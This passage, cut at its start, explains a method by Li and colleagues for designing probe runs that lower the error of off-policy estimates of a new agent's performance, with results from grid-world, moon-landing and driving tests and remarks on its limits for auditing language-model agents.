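Ψ = sum of (new agent's share)² / (share in the combined data),

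taken over all pairs of a situation and an action. Ψ is 1 when the shares match exactly, and their limit on the mean squared error grows in proportion to it.

If the new agent would spend half its steps on payments, which make up 1% of the log, Ψ is about 25. Adding probes that supply a tenth of the combined data lowers Ψ to 4.5 if they run the new agent as in normal use, and to 2.6 if every probe step is a payment. The best probes therefore differ from normal use because they supply more of the steps that are rare in the log.

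A tester can't always jump straight to the desired step, since an agent has to reach a situation through earlier ones. The method takes this into account:

1. Estimate from the data so far how situations follow from actions, and where the new agent would go.

2. Find the reachable pattern of visits that makes Ψ smallest, and turn it into instructions for the probes.

3. Run a batch of probes, add the results to the data, and repeat. Li and colleagues use three rounds.

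They tested the method in a small grid world, a simulated moon landing, and a driving simulator built on real traffic recordings from the company Waymo. The table compares the errors of the estimates. The first two rows give mean squared errors and the last gives 100 times the root mean squared error, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Logged runs | Probes | Log only | Random probes | New agent as probe | Designed probes |
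|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 100 | 5 | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Moon landing | 1,000 | 100 | 121 | 154 | 49 | 31 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

In the grid world, 400 extra logged runs lowered the log-only error from 8.81 to 5.67, but five designed probes helped far more. In the moon landing, increasing the logged runs from 1,000 to 5,000 didn't reduce the log-only error.

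The advantage over running the new agent shrinks as the number of probes grows. With 200 probes in the driving test, the errors were 1.39 and 1.44, and with 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the new agent did slightly better (1.55 against 1.72). The moon-landing estimates also remained rough, with a mean squared error of 31, or a typical error of about 5.5 when the true value was about 14.

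Auditors of language-model agents can apply the idea more easily than they can rely on its guarantees. The theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, but an agent's next step can depend on an instruction from much earlier in the session. For continuous situations, such as positions on a road, the proof also requires that situations be grouped independently of the data used for estimation, but the algorithm groups them using the same log. The method estimates average performance, and Li and colleagues leave probes for unusually bad outcomes to future work.
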